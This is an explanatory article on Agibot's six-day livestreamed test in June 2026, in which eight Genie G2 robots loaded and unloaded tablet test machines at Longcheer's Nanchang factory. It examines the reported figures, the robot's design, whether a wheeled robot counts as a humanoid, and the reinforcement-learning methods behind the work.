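# Agibot's six-day livestreamed factory test of humanoid robots in Nanchang, June 2026

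## The factory, the robots and the six days

From 23 to 28 June 2026, eight robots worked the day shift at a tablet factory in Nanchang, in the Chinese province of Jiangxi, while the public watched online. The robots were Genie G2s, an industrial model with two arms and a human-like upper body on a wheeled base, made by the Shanghai company Agibot. The factory belongs to Longcheer Technology, which builds tablets for other brands. The robots took finished tablets off a conveyor, put them into testing machines, and took them out again. Over the six days they completed 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99%, on a line that produced 17,625 tablets.

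### The two companies

Agibot is young. It started in February 2023, according to Zhang (2026), in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, a report for the business news service Yicai. In 2025 it delivered 5,168 robots, which the market research firm Omdia reckons was 39 percent of the world market for humanoids and more than any other maker shipped. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) gives the production history: volume production from August 2024, 1,000 robots by January 2025, 5,000 by the end of that year, 10,000 in March 2026. The 15,000th came off the line on 28 June, the last day of the livestream. It was a Genie G2, and Agibot delivered it to the Nanchang factory the same day. (Gasgoo calls the factory's owner "Hprose", but means Longcheer.)

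That total is not limited to factory robots. The 5,000th machine was an X2, one of Agibot's smaller humanoids, and the 10,000th was an A3, a full-size one.

Longcheer is an original design manufacturer, a company that designs and builds devices for other companies to sell under their own names. Zhang lists Xiaomi, Samsung and Lenovo among its clients. Longcheer makes smartphones, tablets, PCs, wearables and car electronics, and has manufacturing centres in Huizhou, Nanchang, Vietnam and India. It was the customer in this test, and the tablets were ordinary production. It was also a partner, and staff from its own robotics department, led by Li Long, worked with Agibot's engineers to get the G2 running on the line.

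### How the line is laid out

A tablet line is roughly a long conveyor with work stations along it. The tablets are assembled in the front part. *从跳舞打拳到进厂干活* (朱, 2026), written for the Chinese paper National Business Daily after a visit on the first day of the livestream, reports that this part of the Nanchang line was still manual. In the last section, the finished tablets are tested to check that they work well enough to ship.

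The line uses test machines to answer that question. Each is a cabinet containing a fixture, a holder shaped to fit the tablet. A worker or a robot has to lift the tablet off the belt, seat it in the fixture, wait for the measurement, and then either return the tablet to the belt or put it aside as defective. The section in Nanchang runs four kinds of test, which cover multimedia functions, audio, stray radio emissions, and the "coupling" of the radio and antenna. On this line the G2s did the lifting and seating. 朱 reports that robot arms already work in the testing sections of other Longcheer lines, so the company had automated this part of a line before, but not with this sort of robot.

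The robots' section is at the end of the line, but Li told the Shanghai news site 上观新闻 that dozens of people work before and after the robots, and that all of them wait when the section has a problem.

### From a side line to the main line

The six-day test took place about half a year into the project. The first G2 reached Nanchang in December 2025 and went onto a side line, where engineers stress-tested its loading and unloading and adapted it to factory conditions. The robots moved to the main line in mid-March 2026. Li dates the move to 15 March in 上观新闻's *打破两个全球纪录，智元第1.5万台机器人下线，6天直播成功率99.99%* (2026); other accounts give 16 March.

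At first the robots worked mainly at the multimedia test stations. Agibot (2026) announced the deployment on 14 April, reporting that the project had taken four months from its start to a working installation, including 36 hours to fit the robots into the production line. Much of the preparation before that was done in simulation.

The same day, Agibot streamed an eight-hour shift from the factory, with 2,283 tasks completed without an error. Reports disagree on how many robots did the work. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports one robot, 上观新闻 reports two, and Our Today's *Chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks* (2026) reports four. The camera work may explain some of the disagreement, since Yi's Xinhua feature, *Rare marathon livestream proves China’s smart factory robot ready to work, dependably*,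 describes a camera that followed a single machine. But a single machine probably couldn't have done all the work. CnTechPost gives 18 to 20 seconds for one operation, and at that speed one robot would need more than eleven hours for 2,283 of them. So either there were at least two robots, or a "task" in April was smaller than a full operation.

The reported error count also varies slightly. Yi reports "no major failure" and a success rate above 99.5 percent, which is consistent with zero errors but a weaker claim.

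By May, according to Gasgoo, eight G2s covered the whole testing section. Li counts about 60 problems that engineers found and fixed between the move to the main line and the June livestream, including robots that bumped into each other after a sensor misreading and commands that were lost because two machines used mismatched protocols. On 5 June Agibot (2026) announced a second, longer broadcast on X and YouTube. It would show six shifts and all four kinds of test, whereas the April broadcast had shown one shift, mostly at one kind of test.

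### The June result

The robots worked the factory's normal hours, 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. *智元精灵G2开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖真实作业直播* (高, 2026), a short notice on the business site Caijing, gave the first day's figures that same evening. Agibot (2026) published the totals on 29 June, the day after the test ended.

| | First day (23 June) | All six days (23–28 June) |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 3,086 | 17,625 |
| Running time | 10 h 12 min 47 s | more than 64 h |
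| Robot tasks | not published | 64,828 |
| Success rate | 100% | 99.99% |

The running time of "more than 64" hours is for the section as a whole, not the robots' combined hours. Six eleven-hour shifts make 66 hours, so the section ran for nearly all of the scheduled time. Eight robots working 64 hours each would total more than 500 robot-hours, but Agibot did not use that figure.

The tablet count, 17,625, is the number of tablets that came off the line during the test. Agibot says the robots "contributed to" this output, which is fair, because people had built every tablet before a robot touched it. Some Chinese reports gave 17,625 as the number of robot operations. That can't be right if the robots performed 64,828 tasks, and 高 gives the first-day figure, which is on the same scale, in pieces rather than operations.

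Output averaged about 2,940 tablets a day over the six days. In April, Agibot had said the line normally produced roughly 3,000 per shift, so the livestream seems to have shown it running at its usual volume. This fits the account of Yao Maoqing, the Agibot partner who runs its embodied AI business, who said afterwards that the broadcast was not a show and that the G2s had been doing the same work every day since March.

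The success rate dipped once, to about 99.96%, after a fault early in the run left two tablets stacked and a person had to separate them. It climbed back to 99.99% by the last day.

The six-day livestream drew 20.45 million views across all platforms and more than 200 million exposures, according to 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026). A view here is one visit to the stream, so a person who came back every day counts six times. An exposure means only that some item about the broadcast appeared on a screen. For comparison, 上观新闻 gives the April stream somewhat over 200,000 viewers.

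### Two mistakes in the later coverage

The test ran from 23 to 28 June, but much of the foreign coverage appeared in July, which could mislead readers about when it took place. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), published on 8 July, gives the correct dates.

The other mistake matters more because it changes what the robots did. CNN Indonesia's *Robot Humanoid Mulai Ambil Alih Pekerjaan Buruh, Ini Buktinya* (2026), from 13 July, also carried a second headline for sharing online, with the claim that humanoid robots had assembled 17,000 tablets. The mistake is understandable, since the robots were in a tablet factory and the announcement included the number of tablets. But the robots assembled none of them. Assembling a tablet means handling many small parts in a fixed order, while the G2s in June handled one finished object over and over. The G2 began assembly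 work at Longcheer only in November, when it started fitting speaker units, according to IT之家's *智元：精灵 G2 机器人在龙旗科技产线正式承担喇叭 BOX 安装任务并实现并线生产* (2026).

### The words in the announcement

CNN Indonesia used the wrong verb. Agibot's own terms are defensible but ambiguous to readers who have never seen the line. The company calls the robots "humanoid", although they have no legs. They stood in the section called "quality inspection", where test machines do the measuring. There were between three and four "tasks" for every tablet, so a task must be less than taking one tablet through all its tests. The meaning of the 99.99% "success" rate depends on what counted as a task.

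On 20 July, Agibot (2026) reported "more than 64 hours of cumulative continuous operation", and China Daily said the robots ran "24/7", although the line's published hours ended at seven each evening. The April announcement used "autonomous" alongside "minimal human intervention", which allows for some intervention. Agibot relies most on the word "deployed", which could describe anything from a long trial with engineers close by to equipment that a factory has bought and depends on.

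## Whether the G2 is a humanoid, and why the factory did not use a fixed arm

Agibot (2026) calls the G2 a "wheeled humanoid robot" in its user manual, released a month after the livestream. That is a contradiction to anyone who thinks a humanoid needs legs. Longcheer already had robot arms on other testing lines, so it needed a practical reason to put a robot with a torso and a head in front of the same kind of test machine.

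### The robot's body

The G2 stands on a base 64 cm wide and 76 cm long. All four wheels can steer, so the robot can drive sideways or turn on the spot. It moves at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and can cross bumps up to 1.5 cm high. The robot weighs 185 kg.

The base supports a folding column with two joints, which Agibot calls the legs. The robot folds and unfolds this column to change its height between about 1.23 and 1.80 metres. The waist has three more joints and can twist almost halfway round in either direction, so a G2 can turn from a conveyor to a cabinet behind it without moving its wheels. The head has a screen for facial expressions, which is meant for reception work and has no obvious use in a testing section.

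Each arm is about 70 cm long and can carry 5 kg, far more than a tablet weighs. Its seven joints are arranged like those of a human arm, with three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three at the wrist. The arm ends in a standard robot flange, and the customer chooses what to attach to it. In Nanchang the G2s had grippers, not hands with fingers.

The G2 has a camera on each wrist and one on its head that record depth as well as colour. The head also has a two-lens camera for teleoperation (remote control by a person) and three fisheye cameras that together cover the full circle around the robot. Laser scanners and ultrasonic sensors in the base detect obstacles. A sensor in every arm joint measures twisting force at least 5,000 times a second. Longcheer's engineers also mention a six-axis force sensor, which measures push and twist in all three directions. Agibot's manual does not list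 one, so it may belong to the gripper.

According to the manual, the G2's arm returns to the same position to within 0.1 mm, but its base parks only to within 3 to 5 cm. A fixed arm can keep repeating the same coordinates, but a G2 that has just driven up to a station can't, because its shoulders may be several centimetres from where they were last time. It has to find the target again with its cameras and use force control for the last part of the placement. Any arm on a mobile base has this problem.

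The computer is on board and comes in two versions. The specification sheet from Agibot (2025) names the stronger one as Nvidia's Jetson T5000, a computer made for running neural networks inside robots. (The sheet also gives the G2 26 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, where the manual gives 25. Both have 22 above the base, so the difference must be in how Agibot counts the wheels.)

The G2's two batteries hold 1,652 watt-hours in total and last about four hours. Someone can change them while the robot is on. According to 朱, the G2 can either swap batteries every four hours or run from a cable. An eleven-hour shift on batteries therefore needs at least two swaps. A cable avoids the swaps, but Agibot warns users not to drive the base while the robot is charging, so the G2 has to stay in place while it is plugged in.

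### Two definitions and four machines

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade body, defines a humanoid in *Humanoid Robots* (2025) as a robot with a human-like appearance, "typically two arms with hands, two legs, torso and head", that can work in a place designed for humans without changes to the place. If the definition left out "typically", the G2 would fail it because it has no legs. Its folding column doesn't count as a leg under the international standard for robot terms, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021). The standard requires a leg to support the robot and propel it by stepping on the floor, and the G2's column never touches the floor.

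The part about not adapting the workplace also does not quite fit the G2. 朱 saw printed QR codes on the conveyor and the test machines, which the robots scan to line themselves up. A human worker does not need them. The codes are a cheap change to the workplace, but Agibot promises in its manual that the robot needs no changes.

In the looser industry usage, a robot with a human-like upper body counts as a humanoid. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, treats walking and wheels as two ways for a humanoid to move. It leaves the term "humanoid" undefined because any exact list of features would be too restrictive, while accepting any human-like feature would exclude nothing.

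The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the vacuum-robot company iRobot, predicts that humanoids will get "wheels for feet", at first two and later perhaps more (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Fortune (2026) adds that he expects people to go on calling such machines humanoid robots. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks already counts Baxter and Sawyer, two factory robots from his former company Rethink Robotics, as humanoids. Neither had legs, and Sawyer had only one arm.

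The definitions can be tested on other machines that could do the Nanchang job, such as Atlas and the G2 Air. Atlas, the legged industrial robot from Boston Dynamics (2026), is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 90 kg. Agibot (2026) announced the G2 Air in April as a "single-arm mobile manipulator", meaning one arm on a moving base. The last two columns below use scales that Prather and Keller propose for sorting robots by ability instead of looks. On their manipulation scale, 2 means one arm with at least three joints, and 4 means several arms that can work in the same space. On the locomotion scale, 0 is a fixed robot, 1 is a mobile robot that stays upright with the power off, and 3 is a robot that balances and steps.

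| | Strict definition (two legs) | Looser definition (human-like upper body) | Manipulation | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie G2 | no | yes | 4 | 1 |
| Atlas, standing at a bench | yes | yes | 4 | 3 |
| G2 Air | no | no | 2 | 1 |
| Arm bolted to the floor | no | no | 2 | 0 |

Atlas would meet the strict definition even if it stood at a test machine all day, where its legs would only hold it up. They would also add a risk, since a balancing robot can fall over when its power fails. The G2's wheels are no disadvantage on this job. It is fair to call the G2 a "humanoid" in the industry's sense, but the term describes the robot's shape and little of its work.

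### A guided vehicle, an arm and a brain

Zhang Long, deputy head of Longcheer's robotics department, told 朱 that the G2 is equivalent to an automated guided vehicle (a driverless cart that carries goods around a factory) plus a robot arm plus a brain. This description leaves out the robot's human shape.

Zhang Long also called Longcheer's use of robot arms in testing widespread and very mature. So the company had a proven alternative for this job, and it could compare the G2 with arms as well as with people. The case for the G2, as Longcheer and Agibot make it, goes roughly like this:

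- Orders rise and fall, and products change.
- A fixed arm can't go and do other work when that happens.
- A mobile robot can, because engineers can train it away from the line and then send it the new skill.
- A human-like body makes the training easier, because the robot can learn from recordings of people.

Only the point about recordings is an argument for a human shape. The rest would support any robot that can move and learn.

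### Changing orders, and robots that can move

Li Long of Longcheer says in 证券时报's *智元加速“部署态”规模化落地 开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖机器人作业直播* that conventional automation is rigid and slow to change over, which makes it a poor match for a line that tests several kinds of tablet. This is plausible, though the robot is only part of a changeover. The G2 can save the work of reprogramming an arm, but a tablet of a new shape still needs new fixtures in the test machines.

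Zhang Long's plan is for robots to do most of the work when orders are low, and for people to join them at the peak. Under that plan, mainly the number of people changes while the robots keep working, and a fixed arm is good at steady work. The G2's wheels become valuable when there is too little tablet work even for the robots and another job is waiting for them. Zhang Long has this case in mind too: a factory can move the robots to other posts, which it can't do with a fixed arm.

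That is true of an arm bolted to the floor, but a factory can also put an arm on a cart. The ISO vocabulary includes arms on mobile platforms in its definition of an industrial robot, and an American standard, R15.08, sorts industrial mobile manipulators into classes. 朱 raised this objection on the first day of the livestream, asking whether a guided vehicle with an ordinary or a collaborative arm (one built to work safely close to people) might be cheaper. The article includes no answer on cost from either company.

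Agibot's own G2 Air makes the objection harder to dismiss. It has seven joints, carries 3 kg, reaches 75 to 80 cm and drives as fast as the G2, and Agibot lists "structured industrial workflows" among its uses. Longcheer couldn't have chosen it at the start, because the first G2 reached Nanchang four months before Agibot announced the G2 Air. The G2 can work at heights from the floor to 2.3 metres and has a second arm to hold or steady things. Those advantages would be decisive for some factory jobs, but probably not for moving a tablet from a belt to a cabinet, unless the stations are laid out so that a short arm can't reach them.

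### Retraining

Zhang Long regards retraining as the essential difference between the G2 and a fixed arm. Engineers train the robot off the line, and the result then goes to every G2 through the cloud. He says an arm can't be retrained this way.

This seems to describe Longcheer's current arms more than arms in general. A computer running a trained neural network can control an arm on a pedestal if the arm has suitable cameras and force sensors. 朱 pointed out that collaborative arms are already getting both sensors and decision-making chips, and asked whether Longcheer could add a "brain" to an arm, or computing power to the line. Ai Wen, a project director in Agibot's Genie business unit, answered that the field is moving toward support from outside the robot, with the cloud planning complicated jobs and smaller computers near the robots running the quick ones. Ai thereby conceded much of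 the point, because any part of the brain that can sit outside the robot's body can serve an arm as well.

The better argument for Longcheer's choice is that conventional programming handles some jobs badly, whatever the hardware. IFR expects humanoids to do well at complex tasks that today's traditionally programmed robots struggle with, because of their "human-like dexterity and adaptability". The G2 in Nanchang had grippers, so only the adaptability applies, and that comes mostly from its sensors and training.

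Producing a skill is harder than sending the finished skill to eight robots. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of Aitu, a company that makes sewing robots. Aitu reports a 97 percent success rate at separating pieces of fabric, but only for one type of fabric and one product category. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, calls adapting to unfamiliar materials a key technical problem for the industry. Tablets are rigid and much alike, so a G2 should have less trouble switching between tablets than Aitu's robots have with a new fabric. Switching from tablets to a different kind of object would be closer to the problem Lou describes.

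### Learning from human movement

When 朱 asked about putting a brain on an ordinary arm, Ai Wen's main objection was about data. Language models learned from text already on the internet, but no comparable store of data exists for handling objects. Ai expects it to come from video that people record while they work. An industrial arm has different joints from a person and carries its sensors in different places, so these recordings are poorly suited to training it. Agibot therefore gave its robot a human form and human-like sensor placement to get better training data. Ai put the brains of today's humanoids at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model from 2018, and blamed the lack of data.

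The reasoning is sound but incomplete. To learn from a video of a person, software has to turn the person's movements into movements of the robot's joints. If the robot's shoulder, elbow and wrist bend as a person's do, and its camera sits where the person's eyes were, the software has less to convert and fewer chances for error. The American company Figure makes the same case for its own humanoids. In a passage that Brooks quotes, it says their "perspectives and kinematics mirror our own", so that knowledge can transfer directly from everyday video.

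Brooks thinks this won't produce dexterity, because video records where a hand went but has no data on force or touch. He also cites Benjie Holson, a colleague at Robust.AI, who guesses from published videos that robots trained on demonstrations achieve a precision of about 1 to 3 cm. Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots, so Brooks has a commercial interest here, as Agibot does. A precision of 3 cm is fine for folding a towel but not nearly enough for seating a tablet in its fixture. On the Nanchang line, that step depends on force control and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Human video might teach a G2 to reach towards the cabinet, but a conventional arm already does that well.

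Agibot's other products further complicate Ai's argument. Along with the G2 Air, the company announced MEgo, a kit for collecting training data without a robot. A person works with a special gripper and a camera, and the kit records vision, motion and touch. Recording touch partly answers Brooks's complaint. But Agibot says it designed the one-armed G2 Air so that data recorded from a person's viewpoint lines up with data from the robot. If that works, the robot's gripper and camera have to match those used for recording, and the rest of its body matters much less. A full human shape may still help with whole-body movement, such as bending to lift a box, but the work with the tablets didn't require any.

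### The speed of conventional automation

Alongside its 2025 definition, IFR says humanoids will not compete with traditional industrial robots on speed, precision, reliability or repeatability. Prather and Keller also think humanoids are unlikely to replace conventional automation unless they offer more performance for the money than purpose-built machines, which might happen if one general design is produced at large scale. IFR is more favourable in its trends for 2026, calling industrial humanoids promising for work that needs flexibility, typically in places designed for humans. It adds that they must still meet industrial requirements for cycle time (the seconds needed for one complete operation), energy use and maintenance cost.

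In its statement at the end of the livestream, Agibot granted that traditional automation "remains highly effective in fixed, high-speed, and highly standardized processes", but said its own robots suit work where tasks change more often and the surroundings are less orderly.

By that standard, the Nanchang section looks like a borderline case at best. The robots repeated one routine with one kind of finished object, and Longcheer uses fixed arms for similar work elsewhere. Frequent switches between tablet models could make up for the robots' slower speed, but Agibot's totals for the six days don't include a count of model changes. A faster arm would also gain little if the robots spend much of their time waiting for the test machines to finish.

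### What six days on one line could test

The livestream was a good test of whether G2s can fit into an existing line. The robots kept the factory's hours and handled its usual volume, with people working before and after them on the line. Fitting them in took only 36 hours, which matters because a robot that required a rebuilt line would lose much of its advantage over a fixed arm. But the livestream came after half a year of adjustments and repairs. Later installations should go faster, though they would have to go much faster for a factory to move its robots around as orders change.

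Nobody tested such a move in the six days, because all eight robots worked in tablet testing throughout. 证券时报 reports Agibot's claim that the broadcast proved the robots can be reused quickly across stations. Some evidence supports a modest version of this claim, since the engineers extended the work from mainly one kind of test to all four within weeks. But each job consists of putting a tablet into a cabinet and taking it out again.

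The livestream also did not test the claim about human data, which would require having a G2 and an ordinary arm learn the same job from the same recordings. Comparing the G2s with the fixed arms on Longcheer's other lines would be easier and would probably interest other factories more.

The G2 does have other jobs. In November it was given work with trays of chips, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging* (2026), and there were plans to use it for phone testing, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026). These examples show that one model can suit several factories, which is also true of an ordinary industrial arm. Zhang Long's argument depends on the same robot leaving the tablet work in a slack month and doing something else.

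## What the robots did in quality inspection

The G2s loaded the tablets into test machines, which measured them, then unloaded the tablets and sorted them by the results.

Much of the coverage doesn't distinguish inspecting tablets from loading and unloading them for inspection. China Daily's *China's robots have officially clocked in for real work* (2026) describes the G2 as "performing precise quality inspection tasks", and Our Today reported in April that the robots "performed final quality inspections". Agibot's own wording is often more exact. It described the job as "precision loading and unloading tasks" in April and as "tablet quality-inspection loading and unloading" in July. According to IT之家, when the G2 began fitting speakers in November, Agibot presented this as a step from carrying work to precision work, which implies that it classed the work in the June livestream as carrying.

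The G2's job was to handle each tablet well enough for a machine to inspect it. Calling this "quality inspection" is loose but not dishonest, since a person at one of these stations also loads a machine and waits, and a factory would still count that person as part of quality inspection. But the phrase suggests that the robot itself looks at a tablet and spots a scratch or a dead pixel, which would take visual judgement.

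### The four tests

Agibot and Longcheer name the four tests in their accounts of the livestream but do not describe them. The names are common in phone and tablet factories, however, and indicate roughly what each test involves.

The multimedia interface test normally covers the parts a user sees and touches, such as the screen, touch panel, cameras and buttons. In an audio test, the tablet plays known sounds to a microphone in the cabinet and records known sounds with its own microphones. A damaged speaker or blocked microphone hole makes the recorded sound differ from the expected one.

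Radiated spurious emission is radio energy that a tablet's electronics leak on frequencies other than those assigned to it, for example at two or three times the intended frequency. Regulators limit this leakage because it can disturb other equipment. The test machine measures the tablet's output on those other frequencies.

"Coupling" is the least clear of the four names. Agibot does not specify what the coupling station in Nanchang measures, but going by the term's usual meaning, it most likely tests the radio link between the tablet's antenna and a second antenna inside the test machine. The machine would measure how strongly the tablet's signal arrives, and perhaps also how weak a signal the tablet can still receive. Factories often test the radio circuit earlier through a cable, but the cable bypasses the antenna, so a test through the air is needed to find an antenna that came loose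 during assembly.

The robots don't take the measurements in these tests, but they can spoil them by seating a tablet badly or blocking the door of the test box. In a radio test, signal strength depends on the tablet's position relative to the machine's antenna, so a tablet that sits crooked in its fixture could fail even though nothing is wrong with it. Radio tests also need a shielded box with the door shut, because Wi-Fi and phones in the factory would disturb the measurement.

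### One work cycle

A robot, a test machine and the conveyor together form the smallest working unit on the line, according to 紫牛新闻. One cycle of this unit goes roughly like this:

1. A tablet arrives on the moving belt. A camera on the robot's gripper reads a printed code on the conveyor, and the robot lines up its arm.
2. The gripper closes on the tablet and lifts it off the belt.
3. The robot turns from the belt to the test machine.
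4. The robot and the machine exchange signals, which takes milliseconds, so that the robot reaches in only when the machine is ready.
5. The robot lowers the tablet into the fixture, lets go and pulls its arm back.
6. The machine closes its door, runs the test and sends the result.
7. The robot takes the tablet out. It returns a good tablet to the belt, which carries it on to the next station, and separates a failed one.

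Accounts differ on where the failed tablets go. 朱 reports that the robots pick them out for people to collect, and Our Today describes a period in April when the robots left them for staff. 上观新闻 and IT之家 report that passed and failed tablets both go back to the line, sorted. The arrangement may have changed between April and June, or the line may have a separate outlet for rejects, which could make all four accounts correct.

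The robots also have to work with the factory's software. Yi reports that in April the G2 communicated in real time with the manufacturing execution system, the program that tracks and controls production. Each tablet goes through several stations, so the factory needs a record of which tests it has passed. If a signal is missing, the whole unit can stop even when the arm is working correctly. That happened early in the livestream, when a test machine failed to close its door.

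The difficult steps for a robot are picking a tablet off a moving belt and seating it in the fixture, while turning and waiting are easy. Longcheer's fixed arms already do similar work, so Our Today's claim that the whole sequence "was technically impossible for programmed automation equipment" can't be true in general. A more defensible claim is that the G2 can do the job when the equipment around it is positioned less exactly.

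### The "100 percent" for sorting

A test machine checks each tablet, and the robot only sorts it by the result. China Daily reports that the robots can "automatically distinguish between qualified and non-qualified products" with a success rate of 100 percent. This figure therefore measures how reliably the robots sorted the tablets, not how accurately the tablets were tested.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 tablets arrive and 20 are faulty. The test machines catch 19 of the faulty tablets and wrongly fail five good ones. The robots then correctly sort the 24 tablets marked "fail" from the 976 marked "pass." Their sorting is 100 percent correct, but one faulty tablet still ships and five good ones go to a person for another look.

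To measure how accurate the inspection was, Longcheer would have to run tablets with known faults through the machines or retest a sample by another method. Agibot's totals for the six days don't include a measure of accuracy. Such a measure would mostly reflect the performance of the test machines, except for good tablets that failed because a robot had seated them badly.

Correct sorting matters because a failed tablet placed among the good ones could reach a customer, but it is also the easiest part of the cycle. The robot puts each tablet in one of two places depending on its test result, so a mistake would probably come from a lost message, a dropped tablet, or software that attached a result to the wrong tablet. China Daily does not give the number of failed tablets behind the 100 percent figure. If 1 percent of the 17,625 tablets had failed a test, the robots would have had about 176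 chances to misplace a bad one, which is a decent sample but far smaller than the total suggests.

### How a tablet gets into its fixture

Zhang Long of Longcheer explained to Zhu how the robot handles placement. It uses the printed codes and the camera to find approximately where things are, which he calls fuzzy positioning. It then uses force control, with a six-axis force sensor, to complete the placement.

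The published accuracy figures seem to describe different stages of the work. The G2's base parks only to within 3 to 5 cm. Our Today reports that the robots can adapt to deviations of up to 1 cm on the line, and China Daily gives an accuracy of within 1 mm for loading and unloading. A 4 cm parking error would exceed the 1 cm range, so something has to correct it first, presumably the calibration when engineers set up a robot at a station. After that, the base can stay where it is, and the robot has to handle only the smaller variations between tablets.

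Zhang Long says the camera near the gripper has a resolution of about 640 by 860 pixels, which is low compared with a phone camera. That may still be enough, because if the camera's view is 30 cm across on its longer side, each pixel covers about 0.35 mm. The actual error will be larger, because the lens distorts the picture a little and the tablet may shift in the gripper after the camera takes the picture.

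Small errors of angle also matter. On a tablet 25 cm long, a rotation of one degree about one end moves the other end by more than 4 mm, so a robot could place one corner exactly and still miss the fixture with another. The robot can use vision to bring the tablet close to the fixture, but contact gives better information about whether it fits.

Suppose a tablet is 16 cm wide and the fixture leaves 1 mm of room on each side. The robot misjudges the position and lowers the tablet 3 mm too far to the left.

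- The left edge of the tablet meets the rim of the fixture, overlapping it by 2 mm. Contact comes too early, while the tablet is still above the floor of the fixture.
- The rim pushes up on the left edge only. If it pushes with a force of 2 newtons, about the weight of 200 grams, at 8 cm from the middle, it twists the gripper with 0.16 newton-metres.
- The force sensor registers both the push and the twist. A tablet that had gone in properly would have met resistance later, and with hardly any twist.
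- The robot lifts the tablet, adjusts and lowers it again. This time the edges clear the rim, and the tablet settles flat.

The numbers are invented, but the lifting and retrying follow Zhang Long's account, in which the G2 picks the tablet up and puts it down again when it detects a problem. The software uses how hard the gripper is holding, whether the force changes as the tablet goes in, and how the tablet ends up lying. Zhang does not explain how the robot chooses its next position. The direction of the twist would be an obvious clue, since it depends on whether the tablet is too far left or too far right.

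Reinforcement learning produces this behaviour. In training, the robot attempts the placement many times, and each attempt earns a score, which might be high for a tablet that sits flat and lower for one that the robot pressed too hard. The training program then changes the policy, the software that turns sensor readings into movements, so that high-scoring movements become more likely. After enough attempts, the policy includes responses to bad contact that no engineer wrote as rules.

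Zhang Long regards this as the biggest difference from a traditional arm, because the G2 doesn't need coordinates. The G2 does need the approximate coordinates that the printed codes supply every time, but not exact ones, so his claim is slightly overstated. An arm that moves only by stored coordinates would keep pushing the misplaced tablet against the rim until it reached a force limit, and then stop or damage something.

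Engineers can also put cameras and force sensors on an ordinary arm and program it to search for the right position. Agibot (2025) acknowledges such "vision + force-control" systems but says they are sensitive to their settings and slow to install. Somebody has to decide, for instance, how much force means "stuck" and how far the arm should move before trying again. Yi says the G2's force-control settings don't need to be adjusted manually. If so, the main benefit of reinforcement learning on this line is that training finds the settings.

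Li Long told 上观新闻 that the robots' "brain" can't yet learn a job from seeing it once. For every new setting, Longcheer and the algorithm team have to train the software for the particular process, in both its general and its specialised stages.

### The reinforcement learning pilot

On 2 November 2025, before the G2 came to Nanchang, Agibot announced that it had tried this kind of training with Longcheer on a pilot production line, using its "Real-World Reinforcement Learning" system. The robot learns from attempts on physical equipment, not only in a simulation, where friction, flexible parts and sensor noise are hard to reproduce accurately.

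According to the announcement, the system can learn a new skill in tens of minutes instead of the weeks it previously took. It reportedly adjusted for shifts in the position of parts and small differences between them, and completed 100 percent of its tasks over extended operation. Switching products would require quick retraining and minor hardware adjustments, but no custom fixtures.

Agibot's announcement does not give the details needed to assess these figures, including the task, the number of attempts and the length of the "extended operation". A 100 percent result is much weaker evidence of reliability after 50 attempts than after 50,000. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) attributes most of the claims to the company. Its photograph shows a robot in an assembly cell, and the caption mentions complex assembly tasks, so the pilot may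 have involved a job other than loading test machines.

The two accounts also differ on how close the pilot came to real production. The Robot Report places it on an "active line", while Agibot's announcement describes "near-production conditions". Agibot's weaker claim is probably more accurate, because the company also calls the site a pilot line and the first G2 did not reach the side line in Nanchang until the following month.

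The pilot is still relevant to the livestream because it involved the same two companies and addressed the sort of variation that a robot meets when it seats a tablet. But a skill that takes tens of minutes to learn is a small part of an installation. Several of the roughly 60 problems that engineers fixed before the livestream, such as lost commands and collisions between robots, had little to do with learning to place an object.

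Agibot did not describe its algorithm in the announcement, but it credited earlier research by its chief scientist, Jianlan Luo, and his team. Luo had worked on two methods, SERL and HIL-SERL. SERL starts a robot with some human demonstrations, then lets it improve by trial and reward. HIL-SERL adds a person who can correct the robot while it practises. These corrections reduce the aimless attempts that make reinforcement learning slow on physical machines. Both methods train one robot on one task, which is a serious limit for a company that wants thousands of robots to do many jobs.

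### SOP, a method for training a fleet

Agibot's researchers addressed that limit in a January 2026 paper, *SOP*, short for "scalable online post-training". The method applies to vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Such a model learns a broad range of skills from large datasets, but it is often not reliable enough at any particular job. Post-training is additional training that makes it better at the jobs it will do.

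SOP trains the model on what happens when the robots use it, including their failures. The usual method is to train on more human demonstrations, but those show the task going well. A robot that makes a small mistake gets into a situation that no demonstration covered, makes a larger mistake there, and so on.

Each robot runs the latest version of the model and records its attempts. When it is about to fail, a person can take over and show the correct movement. The robot uploads the recording at the end of the attempt. A central computer trains the model on a mixture of new recordings and old demonstrations, and publishes an updated version every 25 training steps. The robots typically receive it within seconds or tens of seconds and switch to it between attempts, so their behaviour doesn't change mid-movement. The researchers kept the language part of the model fixed and trained only the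 parts that handle vision and movement, which kept each update to about 780 megabytes.

The robots in the experiments did different tasks but shared one model, so the central computer had to decide which data to train on. It gave every task an equal share. Within a task, it divided the share between new recordings and old demonstrations by this formula:

share of new data = e^(α × L_new) / (e^(α × L_new) + e^(L_old))

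Here L_new and L_old are the model's average errors on the new and old data over the last 200 training steps. The factor α, which is greater than 1, gives extra weight to the new data. If the model does badly on new data, the system trains it on more of that data. In a made-up example with errors of 0.4 on new data and 0.2 on old data, and an α of 1.5, new data would make up about 60 percent of the training data for that task. The system keeps this share between 20 and 80 percent.

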